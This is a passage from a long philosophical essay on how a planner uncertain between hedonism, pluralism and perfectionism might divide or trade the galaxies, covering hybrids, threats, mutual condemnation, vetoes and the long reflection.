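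In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse call two views resource-compatible if the same resources could almost fully satisfy both, even though the best use under one view is mostly worthless under the other. Their example is a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise, which might satisfy hedonists and people who mainly value wisdom.

A hybrid use improves on a simple split only if the same hardware serves both ends. If half of every computer runs bliss and the other half runs mathematics, the hedonist and the perfectionist each get 0.5, just as if they had divided the galaxies. In a simple case from Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), one faction wants only paperclips, another wants only staples, and someone discovers a design for staples that can hold paperclips inside them. The equivalent for minds might be a mathematician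 who enjoys every moment of her work. This depends on joy taking little extra hardware in a mind that is already thinking hard, and nobody knows whether it does.

### Why the best uses may leave little room

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument against good hybrids concerns value per unit of resources. If value is linear, some arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the distribution of value per unit to be fat-tailed, with a few uses far better than nearly all the rest. As evidence, they cite the enormous variation in the cost-effectiveness of health programmes and a survey in which over half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They add in a note that the vast majority of possible uses seem to them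 worth essentially nothing.

The survey and the health programmes are weak evidence about minds nobody has designed yet. A better reason to expect fat tails is that value may depend on many features multiplied together. If a hybrid falls 10% short on each of ten features that matter to a hedonist, it is worth only about 35% as much to her as one that meets all ten in full. Even someone who is unsure whether the tails are fat should expect a fat-tailed distribution overall, because averaging over the possibilities keeps the extreme values from the fat-tailed one.

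However, a fat tail shows only that good uses are rare, and engineers would search for them rather than pick at random. The case for hybrids depends on whether the best uses under different theories lie close together. A hedonist's best use might be one short, simple experience, while a mind with memories, friends and projects needs much more hardware. If such a mind needs a thousand times as much hardware for the same amount of pleasure, the hybrid scores 0.001 under hedonism. Even if it were perfect under the other two theories, its expected value would be 0.5005, almost the same as hedonium's.

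A hybrid of the pluralist and perfectionist ends seems easier, since friendship, knowledge and great achievements can all be part of one civilisation. Suppose it scores 0.9 under both theories and nothing under hedonism. With credences of 0.5 in hedonism and 0.3 and 0.2 in the other two, the hybrid's expected value is 0.45, which is less than hedonium's 0.5. If the credences are instead 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the hybrid's expected value is 0.54 and hedonium's is 0.4. A planner could therefore reject the end she thinks most likely to be right because its two rivals are compatible with each other.

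If each view's most efficient use of resources is very specific, MacAskill and Moorhouse think compromise is unlikely to achieve much more than separate shares would. They also warn that people with similar views can make poor partners. For example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, and no activity counts as worship of both. Either of them could probably gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares about the environment. Two hedonists who disagree about which experience is the most pleasant might be in the same position as Annie and Bob.

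Satiable ends need much less from a hybrid. Suppose a satiable pluralist has k at 20,000 galaxies, and hedonists can add something to their galaxies that gives each one a thousandth of the value of a good pluralist galaxy without reducing pleasure. Across 20 billion galaxies, this equals the value of 20 million pluralist galaxies, a thousand times k, so the pluralist would need no reserve.

### Near galaxies and distant ones

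*Stratified Utopia* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes dividing space by distance from Earth. It distinguishes mundane values, such as raising children and enjoying weekends, from exotic ones, such as maximising total well-being. Mundane values need only human-scale quantities of resources, favour the near future and attach to particular physical things. Exotic values are satisfied in proportion to the resources available, give all times equal weight and can be met by simulated minds. People with mundane values would therefore want resources near Earth, while people with exotic values would be content with distant galaxies.

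The essay describes the result as shells around the Earth. The innermost shell is much like the present world, but without extreme poverty or factory farming. In successive shells further out, people live for centuries, have redesigned bodies, and inhabit simulations. The outermost shells contain whatever is best according to exotic values, which might be hedonium.

In the essay's example of gains from trade, the mundane side values near resources 100 times as much as distant ones, and the exotic side does the reverse. If each side gets half of both kinds, each scores 50.5 out of a possible 101. If the mundane side instead takes everything near and the exotic side everything distant, each scores 100.

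The author bases the prediction on four premises and gives each a rough probability:

- Whoever values a resource most will end up with it (75%).
- Mundane and exotic values will have comparable influence when the division takes place (50%).
- The two kinds of value will still want different resources at that time (45%).
- The division will last (30%).

Multiplying these four probabilities gives about 5%. The author says the figure could easily shift, and gives 5–10% in a reply to a comment. This multiplication treats the premises as independent, but if stable values would make both of the last two true, the chance of all four could be higher.

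The third premise is doubtful because mundane wishes can grow. Someone who tells an AI system to make as much money as possible may end up competing for distant galaxies that she never cared about. The same may happen to people who each want to be richer than their neighbours. The author replies that status depends more on the price of what one owns than on the number of stars, and that a race for status is wasteful enough for people to agree to avoid it. Some commitments are also tied to particular places on Earth, such as those of a pilgrim to Jerusalem or the Ganges, who does not want a replica in another galaxy.

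The second premise fails if one set of values dominates, such as those of an AI system that wants something worthless. The author also cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which expanding alien civilisations would leave humanity between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even the low figure would be plenty for mundane values, but it is less than the 266,000 galaxies that a satiable pluralist got in the earlier calculations.

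Tomasik gives reasons to doubt that a division would last. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, is about 110 million light-years across, so a message from its edge takes 55 million years to reach the centre. The inhabitants of a galaxy could break an agreement long before anyone found out, and they could destroy any inspectors. He therefore thinks the easiest time to divide space is before the first probes leave. People could assign regions to each faction, or agree on one compromise payload, either a hybrid use or a fixed mixture of pure ones, and send it everywhere. A shared payload would stop anyone from cheating by expanding faster than the others. Both plans assume that digital agents will keep their original goals for billions of years, which he doubts is achievable.

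The strongest criticism in the comments on *Stratified Utopia* is that the author started from an appealing picture and then looked for reasons to expect it, which the author concedes. The reader who made this criticism also expects a war over values to end with one winner who takes everything, and estimates that the proposal throws away more than 90% of the value in the universe. Even mundane values can compete for the same place. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple in Jerusalem, while others would mourn the loss of the mosque on the site. The author has no solution for such cases, nor for people who would find one another's ideal worlds terrible.

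A more basic limitation is that dividing space by distance only separates people who need little from people who want as much as possible. Linear hedonists, linear pluralists and linear perfectionists have competing ends and all want the outer shells, but the essay treats them as one exotic side. It therefore finds a good place for the reserve without dividing the rest among them.

Location could still help linear ends if some kinds of galaxies suit one end better. Suppose one galaxy in ten belongs to a large cluster, where minds can stay in contact and work together, and a perfectionist values such a galaxy ten times as much as an isolated one. A random 20% of the 20 billion galaxies would give her 400 million in clusters and 3.6 billion isolated ones, worth as much to her as 7.6 billion isolated galaxies. If the others traded her their 1.6 billion cluster galaxies for the same number of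 her isolated ones, her share would be worth as much as 22 billion isolated galaxies. A hedonist whose units of pleasure are the size of a sugar cube would lose nothing by the trade.

### Compromise between two sides

When people hold the rival ends, they can make these exchanges themselves. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems with all the suffering they contain, and animal welfarists, who would remove most wild habitats to end that suffering. Both are racing to build an AI system that would let the winner decide the future, and each has a 50% chance. If winning is worth 100 to each side and losing is worth 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists may care more about species diversity and large animals than about the number of insects, so the welfarists could propose to eliminate 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with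 those the ecologists care about least. Tomasik suggests this compromise might guarantee each side about 60.

Both sides gain from trade because each cares more about some things than others. The gain disappears if their ends have nothing in common and each side's value is proportional to the resources it gets, because a 30% share is then worth no more than a 30% chance of winning everything. If value grows faster than resources, one side may prefer to fight.

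Compromise becomes more attractive as resources grow, at least for people whose value is concave in resources. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes this argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. Suppose two sides each hold half of all resources and the total is about to grow. Each side can accept half of the new total or try to seize 90% of it, and a side that tries and fails keeps only what it has now. If value is logarithmic and the total grows by half, the attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 41%. If the total grows a thousandfold, the chance must be above 92%, because having 1,000 times one's present wealth is nearly as good as having 1,800 times.

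The effect is much weaker if value is linear. The chance of success needed to justify trying to seize most of the surplus is then about 29% when the total grows by half and 56% when it grows a thousandfold, so a side with slightly better than even odds should still try. Drexler notes that a desire for status or for power over others could make the sides' interests less aligned. His argument therefore applies mainly to ordinary wants, which the human share of resources would satisfy anyway.

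Even the best hybrid yields a limited gain for two linear sides. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a hedonist and a lover of freedom who each control one galaxy. The hedonist could make her people freer with little loss of pleasure, and the lover of freedom could make his people happier. But even if each galaxy were 99.999% as good as possible by both standards, trade would only double the value that either person got. Someone who starts with a given fraction of the resources can multiply their value by at most the inverse of that fraction. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, a perfect hybrid would multiply the hedonist's value by two, the pluralist's by 3.3 and the perfectionist's by five. For a hundredfold gain, a hybrid would have to be nearly ideal for a hundred ends at once.

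### A shared end among a million people

Forethought's article describes a trade that can yield much more. In its example, a million people each control a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with "consensium", the article's term for something everyone values a little, such as hedonium or civilisations of flourishing people. Everyone's value is linear, and everyone values a galaxy of her own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium.

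If each person acts alone, everyone produces simulations and gets a value of 1,000, counting a galaxy of consensium as 1. If they all switch to consensium, there will be a million galaxies of it, and each person gets a value of 1,000,000. Each person gives up her simulations but gains a thousandfold, because she benefits from everyone else's galaxy as well as her own. Economists call a good that benefits people whether or not they paid for it a public good. Forethought's article calls consensium a moral public good, because people value its existence for moral reasons and not for what it does for them.

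However, each person has a reason to cheat. If she keeps making simulations while the other 999,999 produce consensium, she gets 1,000,999 instead of 1,000,000. If everyone reasons this way, they all end up with 1,000. Governments solve this free-rider problem by collecting taxes. Forethought favours distributing power widely under a government that can tax people for goods they vote for. Its researchers at first hoped that advanced AI would make voluntary contracts enough, but now think the free-rider problem is surprisingly hard to escape. A person might even alter her own mind so that she no longer values consensium and has no reason to contribute.

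Acausal cooperation is another possible solution. If many distant agents make decisions in much the same way as she does, her choice to fund consensium or to free-ride is evidence that they will do the same. This removes the benefit of free-riding, but only for someone who thinks such evidence is a reason to act.

Each person gives consensium, a hybrid use, a score of only 0.001, compared with the 0.7 that the planner hoped for. She accepts it because her share of the resources, one in a million, is even smaller. The same reasoning suggests that consensium would do much less to resolve a conflict among three camps. If the million people are divided equally among hedonists, pluralists and perfectionists, the members of each camp already share an end. The deal is then effectively between three parties, and a common use has to score above one third for everyone to gain. People will also often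 prefer a narrower deal. In Forethought's example, a nationalist values national benefit a hundred times as much as consensium, so she gains ten times as much by cooperating with a billion compatriots as with all ten billion people.

The result also depends on the shape of people's preferences. Many people today seem to spend a fixed fraction of their money on altruistic goods however much good each dollar does, so a deal that made consensium cheaper would not change how much they spent on it. Forethought notes that the same pattern results from modelling a person as two inner agents, one selfish and one altruistic, who bargain over her resources as described in the previous section. People might also agree on the wrong thing. They could jointly fund excessive punishment of wrongdoers, or leave huge regions of space as nature reserves, which Forethought regards as worth nothing.

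### How many people should share power

If trade among many people can achieve so much, the number of people with a say matters. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) estimates the best number of powerholders, the people who collectively shape the future. It assumes that the correct moral view is linear and divides powerholders into three types. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with diverse flourishing beings, which the paper treats as the correct aim. "Rivals" also have linear values, but their aims are incompatible with the bodhisattvas'. "Easygoers", by far the largest group, care mostly about the Milky Way and nearby galaxies.

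In the model, an auction then sells all the resources in space. The easygoers drive up prices nearby, and the distant galaxies go cheaply to the bodhisattvas and rivals, who have equal wealth on average. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves B/(R + B) of its possible value. A single bodhisattva with no rivals would get nearly everything, even if millions of easygoers had votes and money.

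If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, a group of 100 powerholders will probably contain neither, and the expected fraction is about 1%. It rises to 9% with 1,000 powerholders, 43% with 10,000 and 50% with 100,000, then stops rising because adding more people increases both groups at the same rate. The author guesses that between one in four and one in a million people would become bodhisattvas, depending on how many are strongly committed to doing good, reflect well and start from the right intuitions. If rivals are roughly as common, the expected value keeps increasing until there are about 10⁵ or 10⁶ powerholders.

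The author reaches similar figures in other ways. If people value a shared good anywhere from a millionth as much as their private ends to just as much, the gains from funding moral public goods continue up to about a million people. The benefits of having unusual views represented in moral debate may continue up to about 10,000. But a larger group is more likely to contain a "destroyer", someone willing and able to ruin everything. The author's wild guess is that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people are destroyers. Adding them to the auction model makes the best number of people around 10,000.

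The overall estimate is 10⁴ to 10⁶ powerholders, and the author thinks fairness and other reasons for sharing power probably make the true optimum higher. The figures are very sensitive to guesses about rare kinds of people. They also depend on the assumption that powerholders differ from each other as much as randomly chosen living humans do. Members of a small group that seized power together would probably be much more alike, so a hundred of them might be no more likely to include a bodhisattva than a few random people.

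The assumption that rivals are rare matters most for the surplus. A rough guess by MacAskill and Moorhouse implies that about one person in ten will have linear values, whether selfish or altruistic. If so, bodhisattvas who make up one in 10,000 people would control about a thousandth of the distant galaxies instead of half. Linear hedonists, pluralists and perfectionists are also one another's rivals unless they find a good hybrid. In that case, B/(R + B) is a proportional split, weighted by how many people hold each view instead of by a planner's credences.

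### Threats

MacAskill and Moorhouse regard threats as the greatest danger to hopes of trade. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could offer to treat her animals well in return for some of Bob's resources. She could also breed animals she otherwise wouldn't have bred and threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her resources. After an ordinary trade, both parties think the world is better or at least no worse. After the threat, Bob thinks the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

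Threats could be much worse if people carry them out. A note in *Convergence and Compromise* supposes that carried-out threats use 1% of all resources to create the worst possible outcomes. If goods and bads have equal weight, the future loses only two percentage points of its value. If bads weigh a hundred times as much as goods, the future is worse than extinction. On a view that caps the value of goods and counts bads separately, even a few carried-out threats could cancel most of the value secured by trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if people could prevent such threats, trade would fall well short only on views where value is linear in resources.

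MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that existing laws against blackmail and extortion show how to prevent these threats. The law usually concerns harm to the victim, but here the harm would fall on Alice's animals rather than on Bob. It is also unclear whether groups with very different values would agree to a stricter legal system or keep to it. Little research on the problem is public, partly because publishing it might give people ideas for making threats.

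Some of the three ends are more exposed to threats than others. If dolorium takes no more resources to produce than hedonium, someone who controls 1% of the surplus can threaten a hedonist with a loss as large as the pleasure that another 1% could provide. A pluralist faces the same danger if she counts suffering as bad. A perfectionist who cares only about achievements may not count anything as bad in this way, so a blackmailer could only threaten to destroy her great works or refuse to help create them. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry less about threats to destroy or withhold good things, because someone can usually do more harm by using the same resources to produce bad ones.

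## Moral ends that condemn one another

Unlike a blackmailer, a hedonist might make things worse by a pluralist's standards without meaning any harm, just by filling her own galaxies with hedonium. Nearly all the calculations for dividing the surplus assumed that a pluralist would regard a galaxy of hedonium as no better or worse than an empty one. If the pluralist thinks it is worse, giving the hedonist a share is worse by her standards than leaving those galaxies empty. The shares then work against each other, as in the Mining Safari case from Kaczmarek and colleagues.

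### Who objects to whose galaxies

Some people find hedonium degrading as well as worthless, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written against those who "denigrate" it. The pluralist value functions described earlier don't give hedonium negative value. If a pluralist adds up goods, a galaxy of pure pleasure is worth something, and if she multiplies them, the lack of freedom and knowledge makes its value zero. To give it negative value, she needs a further claim, such as that it is bad for minds to exist without freedom.

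On a critical-level theory, a life makes the world better if its well-being exceeds some level α and worse if it falls short. Suppose a pluralist thinks each mind in her own galaxies exceeds α by 1, while each hedonium mind, being blissful but friendless, falls short by a thousandth. Suppose also that hedonium minds are so small that a galaxy holds a trillion times as many of them. By her standards, a hedonium galaxy is then a billion times as bad as a pluralist galaxy is good, even though each hedonium mind falls only slightly below α.

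Suffering-focused views give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Toby Ord describes a strict version, on which an act is right if and only if it leads to less suffering than any alternative, and happiness has little or no weight. The Center for Reducing Suffering responds to his essay in *Point by point critique of why I'm not a negative utilitarian*. A participant in the forum discussion *Against Negative Utilitarianism* would probably create extra people to feel bliss if doing so caused no harm, but doubts that the bliss would justify even moderate harm to others.

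Someone with this view needn't object to hedonium, which could be free of pain. She would object more to the pluralist and perfectionist galaxies, where people grieve, fail and get frustrated. How much she objects depends on the weight she gives to suffering. Suppose 5% of the moments in a pluralist galaxy are as bad as the other 95% are good. If bad moments count ten times as much as good ones, the galaxy has 45% of the value it would have if every moment were good. It becomes worse than nothing only at weights above 19. MacAskill estimates in draft work that, under moral uncertainty, bads should weigh about four to ten times as much as goods, and at those weights the galaxy would still be better than nothing.

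A preservationist wants space left as it is because, as Baum and Owe explain the view, natural processes created everything in the universe, including life, and so have value even where nothing lives. Some defenders add that it is geocentric to impose Earth's values on other planets. Baum and Owe reply that it would be almost unthinkable to turn Earth into another dead planet, so turning dead planets into Earths seems clearly good. The comparison is imperfect, because killing everything on Earth would also wrong or destroy beings who already exist. The reply is also a much stronger argument for filling space with worlds like ours than for filling it with hedonium.

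### What a negative value does to the sum

The planner has credences of 0.5 in hedonism, 0.3 in pluralism and 0.2 in perfectionism. Suppose that value is linear, and that on each theory a surplus devoted to its own end is worth 1 and an unused surplus is worth 0. If a surplus full of hedonium is worth −c on both pluralism and perfectionism, giving everything to hedonism has an expected value of 0.5 − 0.3c − 0.2c, or 0.5 − 0.5c. A pluralist surplus that is worth 0 on the other two theories has an expected value of 0.3, so it is the better choice once c exceeds 0.4.

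| Value of c | All hedonium | 50/30/20 split | All pluralist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.12 | 0.30 |

The 50/30/20 split is never the best option. With linear values, condemnation changes which end should get the whole surplus but gives the planner no reason to divide it. Condemnation also weakens the argument that a split is fair to every theory. By pluralist standards the split is worth 0.3 − 0.5c, so a pluralist would rather leave the surplus unused if c is above 0.6. A perfectionist would too if c is above 0.4.

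These results depend on how the planner compares the theories. Suppose she uses range normalisation, which gives every theory the same gap between its worst and best outcomes. The pluralist's scale then runs from 0 for hedonium to 1 for a pluralist surplus, with an empty surplus at c/(1 + c), and the perfectionist's scale works the same way. Giving everything to hedonism scores 0.5 whatever c is. Giving everything to pluralism scores 0.3 + 0.2c/(1 + c), which is always below 0.5, so no amount of revulsion could change the planner's choice.

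Range normalisation seems wrong here, because a pluralist who condemns hedonium and one who merely thinks it worthless can agree completely about how good friendship and knowledge are. The natural way to compare them is to give a pluralist galaxy the same value on both views and treat the condemnation as an additional stake. The figures in the table follow from that.

A preservationist objects equally to every use of the surplus, so her objection can't change which use is best. Suppose the planner moves a tenth of her credence to preservationism and shrinks her other credences in proportion. Leaving everything untouched then scores 0.1, while hedonium scores 0.45 if nobody else condemns it. Leaving everything untouched would be the best option only if the other theories condemned one another so strongly that no use scored above 0.1.

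### Adding goods and bads together or apart

A bounded value function can rank outcomes differently depending on whether someone subtracts the bads from the goods before applying it (joint aggregation) or applies it to each and then subtracts (separate aggregation). MacAskill and Moorhouse compare an outcome with 10 units of goods and 1 unit of bads to an outcome with 5 units of goods and no bads. If the function is 1 − e^(−x/2), joint aggregation ranks the first outcome higher (0.99 against 0.92), but separate aggregation ranks it lower (0.99 − 0.39 = 0.60 against 0.92). Under separate aggregation, the extra five units of goods add little because the curve has flattened out, while the single unit of bads falls on the steep part of its own curve.

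MacAskill and Moorhouse think separate aggregation is the more natural method, although under it a single bad star among 10²² can remove half of the achievable value. Suppose one star system of flourishing people is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, so that x good systems are worth 1 − 2^(−x), and bads follow the same curve downwards. A civilisation settles all 10²² stars within reach and uses them all well except one, which it fills with equally intense bads. The goods are worth almost exactly 1 and the bad star subtracts 0.5, which leaves 0.5. That is right at the threshold for a mostly great future, which MacAskill and Moorhouse define as one with at least half the value of the best feasible future. Two bad stars would leave 0.25 and ten would leave 0.001. If a single good system gets 80% of the way to the ceiling, one bad star leaves just 0.2.

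To show how small one part in 10²² is, they apply it to the world's wealth of $400 trillion and get less than a ten-millionth of a cent. Their figures give about four millionths of a cent, which is still tiny.

In this example, the harm from bads has a limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that it should, for the same reason that MacAskill worried about letting suffering saturate. But without a limit, the view is even harder to satisfy. If every bad star lowers the total value by 0.5, two cancel out everything good in the universe, and three make the future worse than extinction.

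### A portfolio with a bad share in it

The satiable pluralist has been the easiest to please so far, because a few hundred thousand galaxies gave her nearly everything she wanted. She becomes the hardest to please if she aggregates goods and bads separately and thinks hedonium is bad. A 50/30/20 split gives her six billion galaxies, which bring her goods up to the ceiling, but it also devotes about 5 × 10²¹ stars to hedonium. If a star's worth of hedonium is as bad as a star's worth of flourishing is good, the bads also reach their limit and the whole future is worth 0 to her, the same as extinction. The total is still 0 if hedonium is only a billionth as bad. She keeps half of the possible value only if a star's worth of hedonium is less than about 2 × 10⁻²² times as bad as a star's worth of flourishing is good.

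Mild distaste is therefore enough to defeat the case for a reserve. Suppose the pluralist and the perfectionist are both satiable, aggregate separately and condemn hedonium. The planner can give the hedonist nearly all of the galaxies and the others their reserves, which scores about 0.5 because only the hedonist benefits. Or she can allow no hedonium, which also scores 0.5. Without the condemnation, hedonium with reserves scored 0.99999. A small shift in her credences would now change her choice from almost all hedonium to none.

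Joint aggregation is more forgiving up to a point. The pluralist has six billion galaxies of goods against ten billion of hedonium, so the balance is positive if a galaxy of hedonium is less than 0.6 times as bad as a galaxy of her goods is good. At a ratio of 0.59, the future is almost perfect to her, since her net surplus of a hundred million galaxies is far more than she needs to reach the ceiling. At 0.61, it is almost as bad as possible to her. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this problem scale tipping, and nobody could estimate the badness of hedonium precisely enough to plan around it.

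For someone who aggregates separately, preventing threats would therefore not be enough to make trade work. If anyone wanted, for its own sake, something she counts as bad, she would have to persuade every such person to stop pursuing it.

### Excluding what a weighty theory condemns

The planner could adopt a veto rule that excludes any use of the surplus that is worse than leaving it empty according to theories that together have at least, say, a fifth of her credence. Because the rule adds up credence across theories, a theory does not lose its veto when it is divided into many slightly different versions.

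The veto ignores how strong the objections are. If c is 0.1, hedonium scores 0.45, but the veto forces the planner to choose a pluralist surplus that scores 0.3. The veto improves her choice only when c is above 0.4, and maximising expected choiceworthiness would already lead her to avoid hedonium then. A planner who can't compare the theories has more reason to want a veto, but she couldn't tell when it was ruling out a better option.

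Vetoes also favour doing nothing. A suffering-focused theory with enough credence would rule out any pluralist or perfectionist galaxy in which somebody suffers, and a preservationist theory would rule out using any galaxy at all. The hedonist would then lose 20 billion galaxies of bliss because the rule treats empty space as a neutral starting point, which she has no reason to accept. Baum and Owe consider the similar argument that it would be hubristic to alter the cosmos while anyone is unsure how to alter it. They reply that people have to make important decisions even though nearly all of them involve some uncertainty.

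Among real people, a veto could turn into a ban on whatever the majority finds distasteful. MacAskill and Moorhouse list this among the ways a broadly liberal future could lose most of its value, since a majority might prohibit the most valuable goods as unnatural. They compare such a ban to most rich countries' laws against MDMA and psychedelics, drugs they consider arguably not very harmful and that a minority values highly.

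Lloyd's property rights approach starts from the opposite principle, that each theory may use its share "as it sees fit". That protects the hedonist, but it gives the pluralist no grounds to object to hedonium unless she can offer something in return. A narrow veto seems easier to defend than either principle in its pure form. For example, nobody's end requires dolorium, so a veto on it wouldn't hinder anyone.

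### Buying out objections

The pluralist has to offer the hedonist galaxies in return for making something different, because a hedonist given galaxies to make less hedonium would use them to make more. Suppose engineers could give blissful minds enough freedom and understanding that nobody would object to them, but this reduced their pleasure by a tenth. If the hedonist, pluralist and perfectionist split the galaxies 50/30/20, the hedonist has ten billion and would need about 11.1 billion of the new kind to be as well off. If the other two contribute in proportion to their shares, the pluralist gives up about 670 million galaxies and the perfectionist about 440 million. Let c be how bad a galaxy of hedonium is to the pluralist, relative to how good one of her own is. With linear values, she goes from 0.3 − 0.5c to 0.267, so she gains if c is above 0.07. The perfectionist gains at even lower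 values.

The compensation the hedonist needs rises quickly if the change is harder to make. If the new minds had only half as much pleasure, the hedonist would need all 20 billion galaxies. The other two would still accept if c were above 0.6, even though they would end up owning nothing.

A buyout has to be almost perfect to satisfy a person who adds up goods and bads separately and puts a low ceiling on how much the goods can count. If engineers removed 99.9999% of what she objected to in ten billion galaxies, the remaining bads would still far exceed what she could accept. Buyouts would also give people a reason to exaggerate their disgust, because objections would be worth money. A hedonist might make her galaxies more offensive to raise the price, which is a kind of threat.

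A preservationist has less to bargain over, since she only wants others to leave things alone. With a tenth of the surplus, she can keep two billion galaxies as nature reserves. Baum and Owe describe a version of this in which "exopreserves" protect alien life and other places of special value, like the holes in a Swiss cheese. This suits someone who values particular places, but someone who values every natural process in the universe would see the development outside the reserves as a catastrophe and the reserves as a small consolation.

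### Keeping the ends apart

Baum and Owe also suggest dividing the cosmos outside Earth's vicinity into segments shaped like slices of a pie, each optimised for a different set of values. The slices need not be equal, and people wouldn't need a global consensus about what is best. The division would keep factions from interfering with one another, and it would satisfy a pluralist who only wanted to live among free and knowledgeable people.

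Separating the slices would not help a pluralist who thinks it is bad that hedonium exists. The ten billion galaxies in the hedonist's slice are just as bad to her a billion light-years away as next door. A difference-making view, on which only humanity's effect on the universe counts, wouldn't help her either, because the hedonist's slice is part of that effect. To be satisfied, she would have to stop caring about anything outside her own slice, and then she would no longer have a view about how the whole surplus should be used.

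One group can manipulate another even from a distance. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* imagines that the inhabitants of Andromeda are total utilitarians who can talk to us but not otherwise affect us, and who want us to maximise total welfare in the Milky Way. If we care about average welfare across the universe, they could create a vast number of beings whose lives are barely above or below neutral, which might take far fewer resources than creating very happy ones. The average would then be close to zero, so adding almost any happy person would raise it, and we would start to act much as total utilitarians do. We could not influence them in the same way, because nothing we did in the Milky Way would change which choices they thought best in their own galaxy. If a surplus were divided, hedonists who add up pleasure could do the same to neighbours who average it, without entering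 their territory.

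## Splitting now or waiting to learn more

A planner with credences of 0.5 in hedonism, 0.3 in pluralism and 0.2 in perfectionism could leave the galaxies unused while people, or AI systems working for them, try to find out which end is right. Whether she should wait depends on how much the answer is worth to her and how much of the surplus would be lost in the meantime.

### What an answer is worth

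Suppose value is linear under all three theories and equal amounts are at stake. If the planner allocates the surplus now, her best option is to turn all of it into hedonium, for an expected value of 0.5. If she learns the truth first, she can give everything to the right end, for a value of 1. Learning the truth doubles her expected value, so she should accept losing up to half of the surplus to learn it. A planner with a credence of 0.9 in hedonism has less to gain from learning, and should give up at most a tenth.

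The inquiry might fail. If it succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves her credences unchanged, she can expect 0.5 + 0.5q of whatever remains. When a fraction L of the surplus is lost along the way, waiting is worthwhile if

(1 − L)(0.5 + 0.5q) > 0.5, which means L < q/(1 + q).

An unreliable answer can be worth nothing. Suppose the inquiry always yields one of the three ends as its answer. If the answer is right 60% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be either of the other two, following it has an expected value of 0.6. If it is right only 40% of the time, hedonism remains the likeliest theory whatever the answer is. Even if the answer is pluralism, her credences are about 45% in hedonism and 36% in pluralism, so she would still fill the galaxies with hedonium. She should therefore not give up any galaxies to hear the answer.

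### What a year of waiting costs

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is the best-known account of what is lost through delay. Stars are giving off energy that nobody uses, and he estimates that each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster forgoes about 10²⁹ potential human lives, if computers could simulate them. But because galaxies last for billions of years, he thinks a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe by one percentage point. This implies that a year's delay loses less than a billionth of the total potential value.

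Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, reaches a smaller figure by counting the galaxies that move out of reach. The affectable universe has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year a year. It loses about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion. A delay of 50 million years would lose 1% of the volume, and a delay of a billion years about 20%. Ord (2020) argues in *The Precipice* that the relative loss is what matters. A planner with linear values should agree, since only proportions affect her choices between gambles.

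The table combines Ord's rate of loss with the formula above.

| Chance that waiting reveals the truth | Largest loss worth accepting | Delay that would cost this much |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | About 4 billion years |
| 50% | 33% | About 2 billion years |
| 10% | 9% | About 500 million years |
| 1% | 1% | About 50 million years |
| One in a million | 0.0001% | About 5,000 years |

Ord assumes the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. If the acceleration stopped, waiting would cost less.

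A catastrophe during the wait is a much greater danger than the expansion of space. If waiting adds a one-in-a-million risk of civilisation's destruction each year, the expected loss is 5,000 times as large as the loss Ord estimates from expansion. If the added risk is one in 10,000 a year, half of the expected value is gone in about 6,900 years. Ord points out that a civilisation spread over many stars would survive disasters more easily than one on a single planet, so it may be safer to settle some nearby stars during the wait.

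### Reaching the galaxies before choosing their use

Much of the loss from waiting disappears if people can reach distant galaxies first and choose how to use them later. Stars would keep burning in the meantime, but Ord notes that they radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Dropping matter into black holes might release 5.7% of its mass as energy. Computers also need less energy to erase information when their surroundings are colder. In 500 billion years, the same energy might support a trillion times as much computation, if anyone could build hardware that worked at such temperatures. Other researchers have questioned this argument, but if it is right, a galaxy kept in reserve could become more valuable over time.

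Earth could also send its decision long after the probes had left. Probes that average 80% of the speed of light can only reach galaxies within 80% of the affectable radius. A radio signal sent three billion years after them would still reach all of those galaxies eventually. If the probes averaged 99% of the speed of light, the signal could leave about 160 million years after them.

The difficulty is getting settlers to wait for the signal and obey it. Ord warns that a civilisation's values might drift until they were very different from its original aims. Probes could carry minds designed to guard a galaxy without using it, but someone would have to choose those minds' values before launch, and mistakes would be very hard to correct. Holding galaxies this way is safer than filling them with hedonium, but it is still a large commitment.

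### How long reflection would take

The idea of waiting is known as the long reflection. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, defines it as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which humanity would work out what is ultimately of value, possibly before attempting anything as irreversible as spreading to the stars (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay defending the idea, concedes that freezing progress for 1,000 years "isn't tenable", but argues that AI could do the necessary thinking much faster.

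*How long is the long reflection?* (Torges, 2026) traces how the expected length has shrunk. In 2018 MacAskill spoke of 10,000 years, or perhaps a million. Torges has the impression that people in the field now take weeks or months seriously. He thinks this conflates two kinds of reflection. One is learning facts, which AI could speed up enormously, especially if people simply defer to it. The other is "becoming", his term for changing what one values.

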